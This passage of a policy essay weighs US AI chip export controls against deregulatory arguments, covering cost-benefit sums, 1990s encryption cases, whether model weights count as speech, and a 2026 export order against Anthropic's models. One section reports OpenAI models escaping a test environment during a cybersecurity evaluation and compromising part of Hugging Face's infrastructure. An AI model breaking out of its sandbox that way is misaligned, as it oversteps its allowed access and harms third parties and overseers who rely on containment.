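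Graylin and Rosenwasser's evidence against the chip controls is weaker. They cite OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to different AI models, where Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Cheap, freely available models can win that traffic without being as capable as the best American ones. They also argue that a country racing as fast as it could would not have discouraged its companies from buying H200s. But China could be planning for a longer race and accept a short delay to avoid depending on American chips.

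### Intent, jurisdiction and relative power

Supporters can reply that a danger depends on intent as well as capability. Anthropic and Google do not want to attack American cities, while China's army trains for a possible war with the United States. On this view step 4 fails, because the permission requirement for a chip sale depends on who is buying.

China's intent is a reason to treat it differently, but not to leave everyone else unrestricted. The government restricts Thierer's own examples, uranium and bazookas, even for peaceful Americans. It does so because it worries about carelessness, theft and the rare buyer with bad intentions.

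The government applies the same reasoning abroad. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The same rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters, which addresses the rental gap that McGuire had noticed. For the five countries, BIS cited the risk that somebody would divert the chips and doesn't accuse the countries themselves of hostile intent. An honest Malaysian buyer therefore has to wait for permission because somebody else might misuse the chips. Supporters who accept that burden for Malaysians need a further reason to reject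 a similar one for American developers.

Opponents of AI regulation who support export controls might distinguish the two risks by jurisdiction, since American courts have power over an American company but not over the Chinese army. Lawsuits work well for harms that a company can pay for, but badly for catastrophes. A developer worth $100 billion that causes $15 trillion of damage can pay for less than 1 percent of it, and would lose no more than if it had caused $100 billion of damage. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. Courts also need a functioning defendant and an identifiable culprit, and they may have neither if an anonymous user does the harm.

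A better reply appeals to relative power. Supporters can say that they want the United States to have more of the world's dangerous AI than China does, much as they want it to have more submarines, and that they never wanted to reduce the total. If an American laboratory gains a new hacking capability, the American government can use it for defence and deterrence, whereas the same capability in a Chinese laboratory makes Americans less safe. A rule that treats the two countries differently therefore makes sense.

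This answers the charge of inconsistency by giving up the catastrophic-risk exception. It also relies on the prediction that a faster American AI industry will make the country safer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the policy of trading safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it assumes that the lead will last, that the rules slow developers down substantially, and that the speed gained is worth more to national security than the safeguards lost.

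Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks all three assumptions are false. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. If a lead lasts only months, it isn't worth dropping safeguards to get one. Supporters of chip controls can fairly respond that the controls are meant to make the lead last, and that a small gap in test scores can coexist with a large gap in how many copies of a model each country can run. But that response supports only one of the three assumptions. It doesn't show that safeguards slow developers much, or that the United States is safer without them.

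### Accident, theft and misuse at home

A supporter who relies on intent, jurisdiction or relative power still has to account for disasters that begin in an American company. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in happened even though OpenAI had no hostile intent, American courts had full power over the company, and the United States was not behind China.

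The incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of a model it has not released. A review limited to public releases would have come too late. Defenders of ex post regulation can reasonably point out that the damage was limited and that OpenAI disclosed it. A company can pay for harm on that scale, and lawsuits give it a reason to do better. The institute also notes that OpenAI reported the incident to European regulators, and cites assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

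The White House acknowledged in the Action Plan that developers often can't explain why a model produced a specific output, which can make its behaviour hard to predict. It proposed research funding, better incident response and evaluations "in partnership with frontier AI developers". These measures are sensible, but they place no duty on a developer that declines to take part.

The theft of model weights is a problem even for someone who cares only about relative power. If Chinese spies copy the weights of the best American model, China gains much of what the chips would have helped it to build. Chip controls would still have some value after a theft, because they would limit how many copies China could run. But they don't prevent the theft, so someone who wants to keep America's lead also has a reason to support requiring better security in the United States.

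Chip controls do almost nothing to prevent misuse at home. An American terrorist who wants help with a pathogen can ask a model running on chips in Virginia. A court can imprison the terrorist afterwards, but the threat of prison may not deter someone prepared to die.

To guard against biological weapons, the Action Plan recommends requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. It calls for enforcement instead of relying on voluntary promises. The administration therefore accepts some prior restraint at home, but applies it to the step where someone turns a design into physical material rather than to the AI model.

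That is a reasonable choice because it targets a few suppliers and doesn't require anyone to judge every possible use of a chatbot. A deregulatory advocate could use it to reject step 4, by saying that prior restraint is warranted, but not at the model's release. However, a private laboratory without federal money could still use a careless supplier. The approach also has no equivalent for cyberattacks, because a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can attack it over the internet without ordering anything from anyone. Checks against hacking would mainly have to be placed on the model or in the defences of every possible victim.

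### How soon will AI become that dangerous?

Thierer's table lists a "distant / unclear timeline" as a reason against precaution. The dispute over chip controls is also largely about timing. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* explains that the case for strict controls on chips assumes AI will become transformative within two or three years, before China can make enough chips of its own. ICLE published the brief in 2025, which puts the deadline at 2027 or 2028. Amodei had suggested that extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that company heads have their own incentives, and added a few years to reach about 2030.

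The argument applies even if China can train or copy such a model, because a government that wants to use AI throughout its army or economy has to run many copies at once, which takes a lot of chips. The head of DeepSeek has said that his company's problem is bans on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. This suggests the controls limit Chinese developers, although DeepSeek also found clever ways to get more out of its chips.

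If transformative AI is ten or more years away, the case for chip controls weakens much more than the case for controls on chipmaking tools.

The Brookings article applied this reasoning in February 2026. It cited former national security adviser Jake Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman, who had argued that policy depends on whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or "plateau for an extended period", and who wanted tighter controls if it would accelerate. The article agreed that a strict chip blockade might make sense if superintelligence were near, but argued that progress from larger models had stalled. It concluded that Trump was right to allow H200 sales.

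That premise stopped holding within two months, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its large improvement in hacking ability. By December 2, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* placed "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, at the center of the debate over technology controls. If the article was right that controls should follow the pace of AI, events since February have strengthened the case for strict controls. The H200 might still be the wrong threshold, and the military case for controls doesn't depend on superintelligence.

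A short timeline also strengthens the case for domestic review. If AI will soon be able to cause a catastrophe, American companies will probably build the first systems that can do it, because they are ahead. The harm then looks more immediate at home than in China. Someone who expects slow progress can more easily reject domestic review, but also has less reason to stop Nvidia from selling H200s to China.

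A supporter of export controls could expect AI to soon be powerful enough to decide a war, yet reliable and secure enough that its developers need no outside check. Anyone who holds this view should defend it directly, because AI's power is not evidence of its reliability. The July incident at OpenAI counts against this view.

### What would the controls have to achieve?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the danger. Let C be what the controls cost each year, L the loss from the disaster they might prevent, and Δp the amount by which they reduce its yearly chance. If nothing else matters, the controls are worth having when:

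Δp × L > C, or Δp > C ÷ L

Suppose, with invented figures, that the controls cost $15 billion a year in lost sales and administration.

- If the disaster is a cyberattack that costs $150 billion, the controls must cut its yearly chance by 10 percentage points (15 ÷ 150).
- If it is a war or pandemic that costs $15 trillion, they must cut its yearly chance by only 0.1 percentage points (15 ÷ 15,000).

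Preventing the cyberattack could hardly justify the cost of the controls. If the attack had a 4 percent chance of happening each year, eliminating that risk would save $6 billion a year on average, less than half of what the controls cost. But even a slight reduction in the risk of the larger disaster would be enough to justify the cost.

The same calculation can account for uncertainty about timelines. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI will become dangerous enough to cause the $15 trillion loss while the controls still hold China back, and that otherwise the loss would be $150 billion. The average loss is then $1,635 billion (0.1 × 15,000 + 0.9 × 150), and the controls must cut the yearly chance of disaster by about 0.9 percentage points. If the chance of the dangerous case is only 1 percent, they must cut it by about 5 points. So two people who agree about everything else can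 disagree about chip controls because one thinks dangerous AI is ten times as likely to arrive soon.

Sunstein's warning matters here because the controls might raise the chance of a different disaster, such as the war over Taiwan that Thompson worried about. ICLE adds that Washington may be unable to restore China's dependence on Taiwan's chips once China has built replacements. If such a war would cost $10 trillion and the controls raised its yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points, that would add $10 billion a year to the cost of the controls. To break even, they would then have to cut the chance of the $15 trillion disaster by about 0.17 points instead of 0.1.

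Controls that cut a yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points would prevent one disaster in a thousand years on average, so experience could not show whether they were working. The formula will also justify almost any precaution if the imagined loss is large enough. Deregulatory advocates usually distrust this kind of argument. In his Mercatus Center book *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer complained of policy in which "hypothetical worst-case scenarios trump all other considerations".

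A supporter who accepts the formula for chip controls must also accept it for domestic AI regulation. Suppose a review of the most capable American models would cost $3 billion a year. To justify that cost, it would need to cut the chance of the $15 trillion disaster by only 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of what the chip controls need. The supporter can answer that the real cost is much higher, because delays would help China catch up. If the delays raised the chance of an equally bad defeat by 0.1 points, the cost of the review would rise to $18 billion a year and the required reduction to 0.12 points. That might be a good reason to reject the review, but it would be a judgement about costs and odds rather than an objection to prior restraint as such.

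## Do the controls fit the claim that AI is ordinary software or protected speech?

Some deregulatory advocates oppose domestic AI rules for reasons that have little to do with the risk of disaster. They argue that AI is ordinary software and should no more need a licence than a spreadsheet does, or that code is speech and the First Amendment protects it from requirements for government approval. Either view is compatible with keeping Nvidia's chips from China. It is much harder to explain why China should be denied American chips but allowed to download American models freely.

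### "Math and code"

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the ordinary-software argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He agreed that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but he thought a ban was hopeless because AI, unlike plutonium, is "the easiest material in the world to come by", "math and code". He wrote that anyone can learn to build it from free courses and papers, and that stopping them might take "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers" or thugs in helicopters seizing "rogue GPUs". He argued that hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, and that the government can ban any harmful use that is still legal.

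Andreessen's essay calls a Chinese victory in AI "the single greatest risk of AI". He thought Beijing wanted AI to control its population and would spread its version abroad through 5G networks, foreign loans and apps such as TikTok. He wanted the West to respond by moving fast. In a copy annotated by the writer Alan Jacobs, the essay's closing plan calls for no regulatory barriers to open-source AI "whatsoever". It also calls for companies, scientists and governments to drive Western AI to dominance, "including ultimately inside China itself". Jacobs complained that Andreessen seemed happy to have the government involved as long as it didn't regulate. A month later, Fortune (2023) reported Andreessen's remark that conversations in Washington change once China comes up, because everyone suddenly needs American AI companies to succeed.

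Andreessen's plan doesn't mention chip controls, and its goal of dominance inside China seems closer to Krishnan's market-share goal than to an embargo. His claim that AI is "like air" is also hard to reconcile with controls, because denying China chips would achieve nothing if AI were that easy to get. The controls can only work if the best AI depends on something scarce, so their supporters have to drop the argument that AI spreads easily. They can still argue that existing law and better defences can handle the dangers of AI.

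### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a more careful version of the claim that AI is ordinary in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took time to spread through the economy. They support transparency requirements and incident reporting, and call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, so they aren't advocates of deregulation. But they reject "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Their examples are licences to build or distribute models, bans on open-weight models, and export controls on hardware or software.

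Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons against limiting the number of AI developers. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and national governments can easily afford to train the best ones. As training costs fall, officials would need increasingly harsh measures to keep the number of developers down. If products depend on only a few models, a flaw in one model exposes every product that runs on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relies on scarcity also has no other protection if model weights leak. They would rather spend the effort on resilience, such as patching software and restricting dangerous biological materials.

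They would also object to multiplying the chance of an AI disaster by the harm it would do. They argue that nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model from which to work out that chance, so estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They think a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That principle is a strong objection to a chip ban justified by imminent superintelligence, but a much weaker one to a ban justified by keeping fast computers from a rival army, since people who disagree about everything else in AI can accept that reason.

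In 2026 the two returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had said he could understand either treating AI as normal and letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, or treating it as abnormal and stopping companies from releasing dangerous products. Thompson thought AI was abnormal. Deregulatory supporters of chip controls take neither position, since they would block the chip sales but allow the product releases.

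Kapoor and Narayanan see nothing strange in that combination. They call the chip controls "a modest intervention" of a kind that countries routinely use to keep a lead in innovation. They doubt only that the controls can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because open-weight models trail the best private ones by a few months at most. So export controls can be a reasonable way to stay ahead of China even if they do little to keep those capabilities from terrorists.

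Calling the controls "modest" is generous by their own standards, though. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts before harm occurs, burdens people other than the wrongdoer, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A chip licence requirement applies before any harm and burdens Nvidia rather than a wrongdoer, and BIS can impose it without public comment. The better argument that the controls are modest is that Americans can still buy the chips and use them as they like.

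*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches similar policies from the opposite premise. It argues that because AI is abnormal, the United States must not slow its defences while adversaries improve their attacks, and the West must keep control of the technology's direction. This argument is a more natural basis for chip controls than Andreessen's essay, but publishing model weights clearly conflicts with the goal of keeping AI under Western control.

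### Supercomputers were ordinary too

The United States has a history of restricting exports of technologies it regards as normal. Thompson's choice assumes that a government with that view will let companies export freely. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of computers, machine tools, and much else, without having to believe that computers were mysterious. In the 1980s, India wanted an advanced Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting. Washington worried that Indian scientists might use it to design nuclear weapons, and eventually allowed India to buy a less powerful Cray with conditions on its use. Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with export controls, is a later version of the same compromise.

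By the 1990s officials measured export limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of today's TPP. Under rules that took effect in January 1996, civilian buyers in China could get a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence, while military buyers faced a limit of 2,000. Between July 1999 and January 2002 the Clinton and Bush administrations announced five increases in the civilian limit, to 12,300, 20,000, 28,000, 85,000 and finally 190,000, which was 27 times the 1996 limit.

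Ordinary processors had reached the limits. In 1999 Apple boasted in advertisements that the government classed its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as a supercomputer. Buyers could link many cheap machines into a cluster, so refusing to sell them a single large one achieved less each year. American manufacturers also argued that foreign competitors would take any sales they lost. Congress was more cautious, and in 1997, after American computers turned up at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, it passed a law requiring exporters to notify the government before selling China a machine above 2,000 MTOPS.

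This history answers the claim that export controls make sense only for a technology unlike any other, but it is less helpful for deciding where to set the limit. The January 2026 rule resembles the increases of 1999 to 2002, because it lets officials approve chips far above the control threshold. But by 2000 companies were selling fast processors by the million, and a determined buyer could almost certainly get them. In 2026 only a few firms could make anything like an H200, and Huawei couldn't make nearly enough of its own chips. So the precedent is a good reason to relax the limits once China can get equivalent chips elsewhere, but only a weak reason to do so sooner.

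### What the encryption cases decided

In the 1990s the export rules also covered encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Posting such software online counted as exporting it if foreigners could reach the site, and two professors sued.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. When he asked whether he could publish it, the State Department told him that it was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish the source code, instructions in English and, at first, even the academic paper. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher's 1999 opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was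 therefore a prior restraint on speech, which American courts treat with great suspicion.

The government argued that code is different because it controls a machine. Fletcher replied that source code is also meant for people to read. She added that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this shouldn't let officials require a license to speak. She also faulted the licensing procedure. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or pass it to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants who were refused a license could not challenge the decision in court.

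Her ruling was narrower than the slogan "code is speech". "We do not hold that all software is expressive," she wrote. "Much of it surely is not." She left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, because Snuffle didn't include any. She also noted that the government might be able to block a publication that would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", but the government hadn't argued that Snuffle would cause such damage. That phrase comes from the Supreme Court's Pentagon Papers case and closely resembles Thierer's conditions for precaution.

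Less than five months after the panel issued its opinion, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case with more judges. Chief Judge Hug's order of September 30, 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), withdrew the opinion. The rehearing never produced a ruling. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the government settled and let Bernstein post his work.

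Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code, but that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. He sued and lost in the trial court. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

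But Martin also wrote that national security can outweigh the interest in protected speech. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them. He didn't decide whether the encryption rules met that test, because the Commerce Department had just loosened them. He sent the case back to the trial judge, so the ruling recognized Junger's code as speech but didn't give him a right to export it.

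### Who opposed the encryption controls?

Civil-liberties groups led the legal fight. The Electronic Frontier Foundation represented Bernstein, and lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union of Ohio represented Junger. Sobel, Rotenberg and colleagues (1999) argued in a brief for Junger's appeal that text in a programming language is scientific expression, even though a computer can use it. Opponents of the controls also cared about privacy, because encryption protects ordinary people's messages and credit-card numbers. Fletcher mentioned privacy in her opinion.

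Software companies argued that the rules lost American firms customers without keeping the technology from anyone, because foreign firms already sold strong encryption. The Cato Institute, where Mittelsteadt later worked, published papers against the controls on free-market grounds.

Nvidia makes the commercial argument about chips today, and its strength depends on what Huawei can supply. The free-speech argument is harder to apply to chips. The 1990s rules covered encryption devices as well as programs, but neither professor claimed a right to export a device. The judge who ruled against Junger at trial called encryption software "indistinguishable from dedicated computer hardware that does encryption". He gave this as a reason to deny the software protection, evidently assuming that hardware had none.

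A better objection is that a government would restrict speech by rationing printing presses, even though a press isn't speech either. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A domestic limit on how many chips a developer could buy might raise the same problem, and that worry helps explain the state right-to-compute laws. A ban on sales to China doesn't raise this problem, because American developers can still buy every chip they can afford. Fletcher protected Bernstein's right to address foreigners, not their right to hear him, and Nvidia doesn't address anyone by shipping an H200.

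### The exclusion for published material

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, today's export rules generally don't cover unclassified software and technology once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread. Posting it on a public website is enough. A developer who lets anyone download a model's weights therefore normally needs no export licence, even though the Chinese army could download them too.

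The diffusion rule, which exempted open-weight models, followed the same approach. It controlled private models starting at 10^26 training operations. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* that the rule also exempted private models weaker than the best open-weight model. Releasing one powerful open-weight model could therefore have exempted every private model weaker than it. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, but the law firm Pillsbury later advised, after a decision by Congress's auditors, that it was still legally in effect.

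One exception to the exclusion for published material is awkward for defenders of open weights. A file for making a gun stays controlled even after someone posts it online if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The machine can make the part without anyone reading the file. Model weights are similar, since people load them into a computer and run them without reading them. BIS could cite this rule as a precedent if it wanted to control published weights, and developers would then have to rely on the First Amendment.

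### Are model weights speech?

Rozenshtein thinks model weights generally aren't protected speech. He was answering a comment, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which warned the government that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. Source code gained protection because programmers read it to learn one another's ideas, but nobody reads weights that way. A typical model has billions of them, and even a skilled engineer reading them would learn almost nothing without running the model or analysing it by computer.

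Rozenshtein argues that model weights don't count as speech just because they can teach someone about the model. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to let someone take it apart. If teaching were enough, the padlock would be speech, and so would robbing a bank to show someone how to do it. Rozenshtein considers the reply that weights are like scientific data, which may be protected even though a raw seismograph reading is just as dull to look at. He answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something.

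The opposing view starts from what a model produces. The lawyer Michel Paradis argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) that rules aimed at language models should have to pass the hardest constitutional test. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which most of the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as editorial judgment. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that AI developers also make expressive choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse. He adds that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. The *Public Interest Comment* (2024) from the Abundance Institute, where Chilson works, applies the First Amendment directly to the publication of open models.

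These arguments are about a model's outputs, so they need another step to cover its weights. A defender could compare the weights to a film on a disc. Nobody reads the pits on the disc, but a law against selling discs is a law against films. Rozenshtein accepts a similar argument for video games, and accepts that people may have a right to use AI models, but he replies that most of them use models over the internet and don't need the weights. This is his weakest point, because a government couldn't ban paperbacks on the ground that most readers have a library card, and some people want their own copy of a model so that no company can watch or limit what they do with it.

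The disc comparison also has a weakness, because a film's makers chose its content and that content is fixed, while a model can produce a poem for one user and a working cyberattack for another. A court might therefore look at what the rule is trying to stop. Officials would clearly be regulating speech if they blocked a model because of the political opinions in its output, but they would have a good argument that they were regulating what it does if they blocked it because it could break into a power company's computers.

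Even if publishing weights counts as speech, the government might still be able to restrict it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which Rozenshtein also discusses, a federal appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it. However, a licence requirement for publishing weights could fail for the same procedural reasons as the one for Snuffle, because the 2018 export control act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual court review.

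Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, take the possibility of catastrophe seriously but still find that the Constitution places "significant constraints" on how the government can respond. In mid-2026, the year the government applied export controls to an American model, Dean Ball called for lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using advanced AI is protected expression. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he wanted lawyers to get past "'code is speech' copium" and conceded that national security would make it hard. Only months earlier, Ball had argued for tighter controls on chipmaking tools, which is consistent with his position on AI because a lithography machine doesn't express anything.

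### Scarce chips and unlimited copies

Supporters of chip controls often need a distinction between chips and model weights that holds whatever the courts decide about weights. The obvious one is that chips are physical objects. An H200 comes from one of a few factories, costs tens of thousands of dollars and can be in only one place. If a hundred chips get past the controls, China has only those hundred, but it can copy a single set of weights as many times as it likes, so a control on weights has to work every time.

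The distinction is a good reason to control hardware first. In the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that developers often publish the basic designs of their models, while training the most advanced ones takes large clusters of advanced chips. Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium. They are right about anyone who only wants to run a published model. But chips are a bottleneck for a country that wants to train the best models and run them for a billion people, though they are harder to control than uranium.

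But ease of copying can be a reason for more caution. A chip that goes to the wrong buyer wears out or becomes obsolete within several years, and the US government can refuse the next shipment. Nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. Before release, the weights may be on a single company's servers, where they are about as easy to control as they will ever be. Publishing a dangerous model therefore fits Thierer's exception better than selling a chip does, at least on his condition that the harm be irreversible.

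The physical distinction shows that controlling weights after release is impractical. To conclude that developers should be free to release them, an advocate also needs the speech argument or an argument that the benefits of open models exceed the harm.

### Chips China can't buy and models it can download

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for strict chip controls but also encourages developers to publish open-weight models. China can then download, for free, models that American companies trained on chips China isn't allowed to buy.

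One reply is that a model is of limited use without chips to run it. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with eight of them can hold the model (8 × 141 = 1,128). If each server could handle 100 users at once (an invented figure), a country would need 100,000 servers, or 800,000 chips, to serve ten million users at once. That is nearly as many H200s as Khawam thought the January 2026 rule would allow China to buy.

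The reply is therefore strong for any use on that scale. It fails for a small team of hackers, who may need only the one server, because China has had enough chips for that all along.

A downloader also saves the cost of training, but this matters less than one might expect. Suppose a developer trains an open model with 10^26 operations, the diffusion rule's threshold. An H200 can do 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice:

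10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

That is equivalent to 29,000 H200s running for a hundred days. In principle, 900,000 H200s could do the same work in a little over three days. On these figures, someone who worries about China's total computing power should worry much more about a year of H200 sales than about one open release. The calculation leaves out what the developer learned from choosing the data and from failed experiments, and a Chinese company also gets some of the benefit of that knowledge.

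The Action Plan relies more on a different reply, that open models spread American standards. If American companies don't publish good models, developers in Brazil or Indonesia will build on Chinese open-weight models, which were already very popular by 2026. A model published openly for developers in Brazil is also available in China, so the United States has to accept that Chinese companies will use it too.

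That argument is reasonable when applied to Brazil, but when applied to China it resembles Sacks's case for selling older chips, and supporters of chip controls who reject his case should be careful about using it. Dependence on open models gives Washington even less leverage than dependence on chips. Nvidia can stop shipping chips, but a developer can't take back weights that a Chinese company has saved, and the developer earns nothing from the download. In the open model's favour, it gives away much less computing power than a large sale of chips.

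Supporters can also argue that withholding American weights is pointless while Chinese companies publish their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "marginal risk" framework, which researchers use to compare the danger of an open release with the danger of what is already available. If an American model is no better at hacking than a Chinese one already online, publishing it adds little danger. This argument works well for most open models.

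The argument for controlling chips but not open models doesn't work for an American open model that is far ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose a developer planned to publish the weights of a model with the hacking ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos in April 2026. Chinese intelligence would need only a few servers to run it, and no Chinese model would offer the same ability. Any help the release gave to American standards in Brazil would do little to offset the harm. Anyone who would stop Nvidia from selling China a Blackwell chip on security grounds has at least as good a reason to stop that release, unless the First Amendment forbids it. They would also need someone to test the model before its release, because judging whether it is far ahead requires measuring what it can do.

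## What happened when export controls were applied to an American AI model?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after officials learned of a reported weakness in the models' cyber safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Until then, people could support export licences for chips without saying whether models should need them too. Most of the prominent advocates of deregulation who responded to the order opposed it, including some who accept limits on selling chips to China.

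### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was on general sale, while only a small group of organisations could use Mythos 5, for cyber defence.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the letter, quoted by News Times (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person". That covered foreigners abroad, those in the US on work visas, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but not American citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

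The Commerce Department lifted the order in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

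In between, Anthropic added a filter to address the reported weakness. The company acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often. According to DW, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

It is hard to tell whether the filter or the promises mattered more. Anthropic says government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the filter may not have reduced the danger much. The promises about future models went well beyond fixing this one.

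### The legal route

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department regularly sends such letters about chips and chipmaking tools bound for specific Chinese buyers. This letter was unprecedented in its breadth, since it covered nearly everyone in the world.

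The letter cited two legal powers, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. One is a regulation on exports to military-intelligence users in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. This matches Lutnick's stated fear that such users would get hold of the models, but it doesn't explain why a Briton needed a licence. The other is a provision of the 2018 export control act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. That seems a better basis for a worldwide order, but the government still has to show that an export is taking place.

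When a customer in London uses Fable 5, they send a question and get an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. For a foreigner inside the United States, the deemed-export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, and according to the essay, an answer probably isn't one. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Rozenshtein points out that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 because export controls had not traditionally covered the use of American software over the internet.

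The government could reply that a model's answers can reveal the model itself, because a rival can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies. This technique is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of using it. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an answer one.

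Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument the government could make. Export law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer might count if it helped someone build a controlled hacking tool. That could justify blocking some answers, but not a recipe requested by a British user. To justify blocking everything, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the two kinds of request, which the two sides disputed.

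Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. Only Anthropic's staff had access to the weights, so the order's legal basis was firmest where it kept the company's foreign engineers away from the model. Rozenshtein warned that some of those engineers might have been needed to fix it.

Rozenshtein found the legal framework "facially plausible", and the Harvard essay called the order's legal backing novel and uncertain, but neither article calls the order plainly unlawful. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so this case may never produce a ruling. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law required no such review.

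### The voluntary review of June 2

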